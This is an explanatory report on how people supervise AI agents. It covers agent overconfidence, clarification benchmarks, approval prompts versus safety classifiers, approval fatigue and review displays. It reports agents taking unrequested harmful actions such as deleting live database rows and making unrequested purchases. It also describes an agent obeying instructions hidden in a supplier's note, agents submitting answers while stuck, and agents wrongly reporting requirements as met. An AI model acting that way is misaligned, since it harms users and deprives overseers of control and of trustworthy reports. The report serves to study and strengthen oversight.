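In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. After finishing, the GPT agent estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. Agents were also overconfident halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), where their confidence averaged 77% but they went on to succeed in 31% of cases.

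A developer can correct consistent overconfidence by checking past results. If actions rated at 90% turn out right only 60% of the time, the software can treat a 90% rating as 60%. But this doesn't help when good and bad work get the same rating, and in the programming study the ratings of successes and failures overlapped almost completely. The ratings from some of Pathak and Krishna's models were even less useful. One model gave 50 for every dropped object, and another gave 100 even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined.

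Confidence estimates are harder to use for expensive actions. The agent should ask before making the $500 payment unless it is more than 99.56% sure, so the shop would need estimates precise enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. In the programming study, Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%. A rough estimate is enough for cheap actions, where the agent can proceed with a few percent chance of error. Fixed tiers are safer for expensive actions.

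*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should track the chance that the whole task succeeds, because many different steps can lead to a good result and "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step. That estimate is useful when an agent is deciding whether it needs help, but not for deciding which actions need approval, because a task's chance of success doesn't show whether a particular action is harmful. For example, an agent with little hope of satisfying an angry customer can still safely look up her order, while one that is sure to finish its task may delete something along the way.

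### KnowNo's guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robots That Ask For Help* how to get a guaranteed success rate from a model whose confidence is unreliable. Their robot planner, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set of, say, 400 similar situations and mark the correct option in each. For each situation, they compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model did badly.

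Suppose the robot is allowed to fail in 15% of cases. The researchers sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 85% of 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. It acts if only one option is left and asks the person to choose if both bowls are left.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. A new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places among the calibration scores. In at least 341 of those places, its score is no higher than the limit, so the robot keeps the correct option. This happens at least 85% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. With a worse model, the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter limit that makes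 it hold for 99% of such sets. For jobs with several steps, they score the whole sequence by its worst step.

In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75% and the robot reached 74%, compared with 38% without help. To achieve this, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72% of steps. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended the idea to teams, in which a robot with more than one option left can ask another robot or a user.

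The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration set, so a shop would have to recalibrate after changing its products or its model. It also requires the person to choose correctly, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors often won't. The guarantee limits how often the robot fails but not how much the failures cost. The 15% that fail could include all the $4,000 payments, unless the shop calibrates each risk tier separately.

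### Agents that ask too little

In 2026, researchers built several benchmarks to test whether agents ask for information they need. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races didn't define "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that revealed a withheld fact only if the agent asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

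| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, has to ask | Programming tasks, told everything | Programming tasks, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is steep partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent could almost never solve by guessing, and missing one fact was enough to fail. The agents' questions are more informative than the size of the drop. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14% of the hidden facts and Claude 61%, and only a little over half of each model's questions were relevant. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

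Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, Ask-F1. If *P* is the share of questions that are relevant and *R* is the share of hidden facts uncovered, the score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). An agent that uncovers 80% of the facts with fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. The right time to ask was often in the middle of the job, because many gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, it uncovered 11% of the facts instead of 61%.

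Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested four of them on 43 planning tasks. When the models had to ask for the hidden facts, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, produced an impossible first plan in 98%. When they had all the facts at the start, the four models failed in this way in only 5–28% of tasks.

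Asking more questions wasn't enough to uncover the important facts. Many of these facts had an irrelevant counterpart that sounded just as important but didn't affect the best plan, such as the return time of a different vehicle. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant counterparts. On the largest group of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the important facts. The benchmark is stricter than most offices, though, because the person doesn't answer general questions like "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher probably would.

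Whether agents ask for permission seems to depend on the user's instructions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents asked before acting in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly for confirmation, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. On tasks that called for finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time.

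### Agents that ask too much

The same agents also ask unnecessary questions. Of the 609 questions they asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured how many of an agent's questions a user could do without. They ran eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users and limited the number of optional questions. Confirmations that the company's rules required didn't count toward the limit. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and another one if the agent could have avoided asking it.

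Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on people's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain that came from asking. They kept 86–94% of their total score, but that range understates the effect of the limits because they could earn much of the score without asking anything. Merely telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by 16%.

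Models that asked more questions didn't necessarily gain more from asking. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per job and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. It may therefore be worth letting a better model ask more questions, even though it needs fewer.

Two other experiments found diminishing returns from asking more questions. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), database agents tended to stop asking too soon, and forcing them to continue helped, but each extra question added less. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), average success rose from about 15% without questions to over 21% with a moderate number, then leveled off or fell with more. A fixed limit is a reasonable start for optional questions, but it shouldn't apply to requests for permission to take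 irreversible actions. For example, an agent that has used all three of its allowed questions on a customer's preferences must still ask before it deletes her account.

### Why logs don't show the right moment

A shop can't easily learn from its own records when an agent should ask, because each case shows what happened after the agent acted or after it asked, never both. If the agent paid a supplier without asking and all went well, it may have known the account number or guessed it. Trinh and colleagues make the same complaint about ordinary benchmarks, which give a lucky guess and a careful question the same score. If the payment went wrong, the log shows the loss but not whether the employee would have caught the mistake. When the agent did ask, the employee's approval doesn't prove that she checked the details.

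Comparing tasks where the agent asked with tasks where it didn't is also misleading, because agents tend to ask more on difficult tasks. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on tasks that also failed with the original request. Among attempts at the same task, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five.

Benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the hidden facts. Tang and colleagues' solver can calculate the value of a question that nobody asked. Trinh and colleagues used their hidden facts to train a 32-billion-parameter model. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of facts uncovered. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming.

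A shop has no such answer key, but it can collect some of the missing evidence. Before each question, the agent could save what it would have done without an answer. If the answers to one kind of question rarely change what the agent would have done, it can stop asking that kind. The shop could also have a careful reviewer check a random one in fifty of the actions that the agent would normally take without asking. This would give an estimate of *p* for the cases that the shop's log otherwise covers least.

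## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve?

An experiment with 1,053 people suggests that people mostly miss an agent's mistakes when asked to approve its actions. Anthropic reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post announcing that, by default, its coding agent would no longer ask subscribers on most plans to approve each action. Instead, a *classifier*, here a model that checks each tool call, blocks the ones it considers dangerous.

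### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study and answer its permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

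The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
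| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both checks, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That rate is 76 percentage points higher than the person's alone and about half a point higher than the classifier's alone.

Adding a person helps even less than the 13.6% would suggest. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They stopped 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too. A company that wants a person to back up an automatic check should therefore measure how well that person does on the cases the check lets through.

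The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The 13.6% may not apply to every office. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. Its post doesn't list the commands or say how often the testers or the classifier wrongly rejected one, so readers can't assess the full downsides of either kind of review.

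Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, commented on the results a day later in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

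Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These developers did have something to lose, but they had chosen their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Flagged sessions also aren't typical.

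### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review the prompts, because careful and careless users can have the same rate.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful developer refuses 9 of the dangerous ones, along with 21 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. A careless developer refuses 30 requests at random, and most likely none of the 10 is among them. Both have approved 97%. In the symbols used earlier, where *e* is the share of bad proposals, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer stops:

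approval rate = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

When 1% of requests are dangerous (*e* = 1%), raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often people approve harmless requests. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted a dangerous request.

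The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they don't approve everything. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch either, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done in a different order. Users also get more information when they review a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

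In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust. A product that loosens its rules after a long run of approvals could be relying on approvals given without careful review.

### Approval fatigue

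*Approval fatigue* is the decline of attention when a person has to approve many proposals, most of them harmless. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. Google DeepMind expects some attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than an experiment with people, to conclude that if a reviewer's attention is a fixed budget, a system that sends her five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five.

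Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review, or the lack of it, played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" is agreeing to run whatever that script contains.

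Fatigue can't be the main cause of the 13.6% catch rate, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts. The later drop from 17% to 5% suggests that fatigue made the rate worse, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If fast clickers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than slow readers did, the late group contained more careless people to begin with.

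Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group saw only ten prompts, including all seven overreaching actions, because Claude Sonnet 5 had already approved eight harmless ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

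A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants took about 11 minutes on average to finish the whole study, so people can approve unrequested actions without being worn out. A study this short can't show what effect fewer prompts would have over a working day.

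Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Yan counted both actions as overreach, but many travellers might welcome the phone call. Excluding the call raises that group's catch rate to about 68%.

### Dangers that almost never come

People caught far more mistakes in Yan's study and in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) than in Anthropic's study. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some volunteers saw a short description of the action. Others also saw the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a sentence stating the combined effect.

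| Study | Reviewers | Bad proposals | Catch rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 lay people | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

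The tasks and reviewers differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of rarity. Psychologists have isolated it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

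In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. They separated *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell a target from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence someone needs before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but made people require much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

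Demanding more evidence for a rare event is partly reasonable. Suppose some suspicious feature, such as a deletion in an unfamiliar folder, is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with that feature has a 95% chance of being dangerous. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the chance is only 2%, and a developer who approves the command will be right 98% of the time. But if the deletion could cost $50,000 and refusing a harmless one costs her $5, she should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above 0.01%.

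Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing bad happens.

Rarity doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people found 70% of the targets even when only 1% of images had one. But those people knew what they were looking for. Anthropic's testers didn't know they were supposed to look for anything, and they had coding work to do, as real users of an agent do.

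Planting extra targets can change how often people expect to find one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one of every ten displays. The students got better at finding the real Ts when the researchers added extra displays with a known target and pointed it out afterwards. In earlier studies, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they were filmed or had to wait before answering. Airport security already inserts fake weapons into images of real bags, mainly for training and monitoring. A company could insert fake dangerous proposals among the real ones, but they would have to resemble the real dangers, because the students improved most on the kind of target that the researchers had planted most often. For example, practice at spotting fake deletions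 might not help reviewers much with spotting a payment to the wrong account.

The effect of rarity is also a reason to be cautious about the better catch rates in the table. If the volunteers with the fullest prompt had kept the same rates on 1,000 requests with only 10 unsafe ones, they would have stopped about 8 unsafe requests and about 140 harmless ones. Few offices would put up with so many wrong refusals for long, so reviewers would probably start refusing fewer requests and miss more unsafe ones.

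### Automation bias

People can also miss common mistakes because a machine has suggested an answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

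Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after statistical adjustment.

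Both experiments compared good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap is the help that the doctors lost when the advice was wrong. A study also needs a group without advice to measure how much worse people do with bad advice than on their own. For approvals, though, good against bad is the relevant comparison, because a reviewer always sees the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Reviewers at an approval gate normally see the agent's decision first.

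### Mistakes that look like good work

An attentive reviewer can still miss a mistake when the approval request shows no sign of it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows both the user's restriction and where the file's contents came from can tell that the request is wrong.

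Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the experiment were of this kind. With the short prompt, volunteers approved 55% of all unsafe requests. Adding the exact values of the tool call reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's instructions and a complete log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. Also stating the combined effect reduced it to 24%, but with only 20 people per group, the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the two most detailed prompts.

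Code that passes its tests is even more convincing than an ordinary file name. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning it failed the automatic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

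The programmers readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). (One attempt had no usable result.) In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that a redesigned display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident at finding errors but not noticeably more accurate.

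Most of the programmers who missed a defect had done some checking. One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

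- In 6, the programmer relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, the programmer tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one.
- In 5, a test exposed the defect, but the programmer didn't realise what the result meant.
- In 4, the programmer recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.
- In 28, the programmer fixed it, twice by editing the code directly and otherwise after a relevant test.

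The largest group of failures came from people who checked without a particular mistake in mind. Telling them to check more would probably not help much, since they had already checked and felt reassured. Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

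Feedback on their own mistakes seemed to help the programmers. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the improvement. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. The 39% average includes this second round, when the programmers had just seen their results. A developer who merges faulty code may not get that feedback for months.

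A visible failure may also make people more careful, but one correct task afterwards may be enough to make them relax again. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is a hint at most.

The results also varied greatly with the defect. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's code merged back-to-back gym classes into one long booking. These were small exercises with planted errors, so the 39% shouldn't be read as a general catch rate for programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

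## How do people supervise agents in practice, and what helps them?

People who work with agents every day do much of their supervising outside approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they kept coding agents under control. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

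Some supervision happens before the agent has a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did, partly because they relied on the prompt for each task and seldom wrote standing instructions.

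In co-planning, the developers broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. When an agent's plan kept missing the point, one of them wrote the crucial lines of code by hand. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give. An agent fills the gaps in a vague plan with its own decisions, and a few hours later it may decide the same question differently. But explaining everything can take more effort than the agent saves.

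The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless something seemed wrong. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting a running agent didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and how strictly they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demos. Code someone else wrote is slow to understand. A developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while figuring out how the agent's code worked. Each repair also requires another full review, because the agent may have changed something else.

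Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. That fits Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real Claude Code use, in which half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, leaving little to watch. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, too long for a developer to supervise with a glance. Short stretches of work were common outside programming too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed systems in 26 fields and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

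Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the interviews show what some well-equipped programmers do rather than how common each habit is. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, found similar practices in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists audited, monitored and steered their agents. A Social Science Research Council summary lists what the scientists needed to do this well: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the chance to step in before a small error spreads. The shop employee who approves refunds has control and the chance to step in at her gate. But she may not know the agent's limits if nobody has told her that it sometimes reads old price lists, and she may not see enough of its actions if her screen doesn't show which list it used.

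### Shortcuts in review

Developers couldn't check everything, so they used shortcuts. Some treated the plan they had approved as an accurate account of what the agent then did. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

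Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A shortcut is riskier when the evidence comes from the agent itself. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, and the tests will then pass. One developer argued that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests. That is a reasonable division of labour, but they would still have to read the tests carefully.

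Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. If they fail on the same tasks, both will be wrong on 10%, and comparing them doesn't help. Agents trained on similar material probably fall somewhere in between.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

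In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to get a password or other access, and 11% to get approval. These figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

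People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Others had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves, so an interruption does not always mean someone caught a mistake. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

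The change in approvals should explain part of the rise in interruptions. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she has switched the prompts off, she can stop the command only by interrupting. She may therefore interrupt more often without stepping in more often overall.

### Three ways to show what an agent did

A person who returns to a finished job needs a record she can check without redoing the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how to present that record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype.

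In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

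In the aquarium task, the agent made mistakes that were easy to overlook. In six attempts it couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and several checked it only when the final answer looked odd.

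The researchers then made three shorter summaries by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers produced with GPT-4o. The Flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The Citation design was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The Specification was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full record was always available.

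| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer | Average preference rank, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s | 2.08 |

The Specification did best, but its lead over the Flowchart comes from six judgments. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the Specification's may have been easier. People spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the Specification, and some found it confusing because it didn't follow the order of the work. They opened the full record eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation design.

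Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium job would show the agent opening the website, finding the prices and multiplying them, which is a sensible process, but it could easily hide that one of the prices was a guess. A list of assumptions shows the reviewer the guess, and participants praised that list highly.

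For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist and the assumptions with the original record. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant screenshot and passage, and an icon showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers produced with GPT-5, half of them wrong. They used the old display for four answers and the new one for the other four.

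### What a study of twelve people can show

The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread between individual results:

*g* = *J* × (average with new display − average with old display) / *s*

*s* is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, a measure of that spread. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

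Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after correction. If the times follow a bell curve, a random successful check with the new display would be faster than one with the old display about two times in three. Across all answers, including those that people misjudged, the new display was faster by only 0.29 standard deviations.

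Accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that this gain came entirely from wrongly rejecting two fewer good answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

The most worrying result is that people became more confident in their mistaken judgments. They missed 11 wrong answers with each display, but their average confidence in those judgments rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.85. The checklist may be the cause. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. A safer display would distinguish what the agent reported from what a separate check had confirmed.

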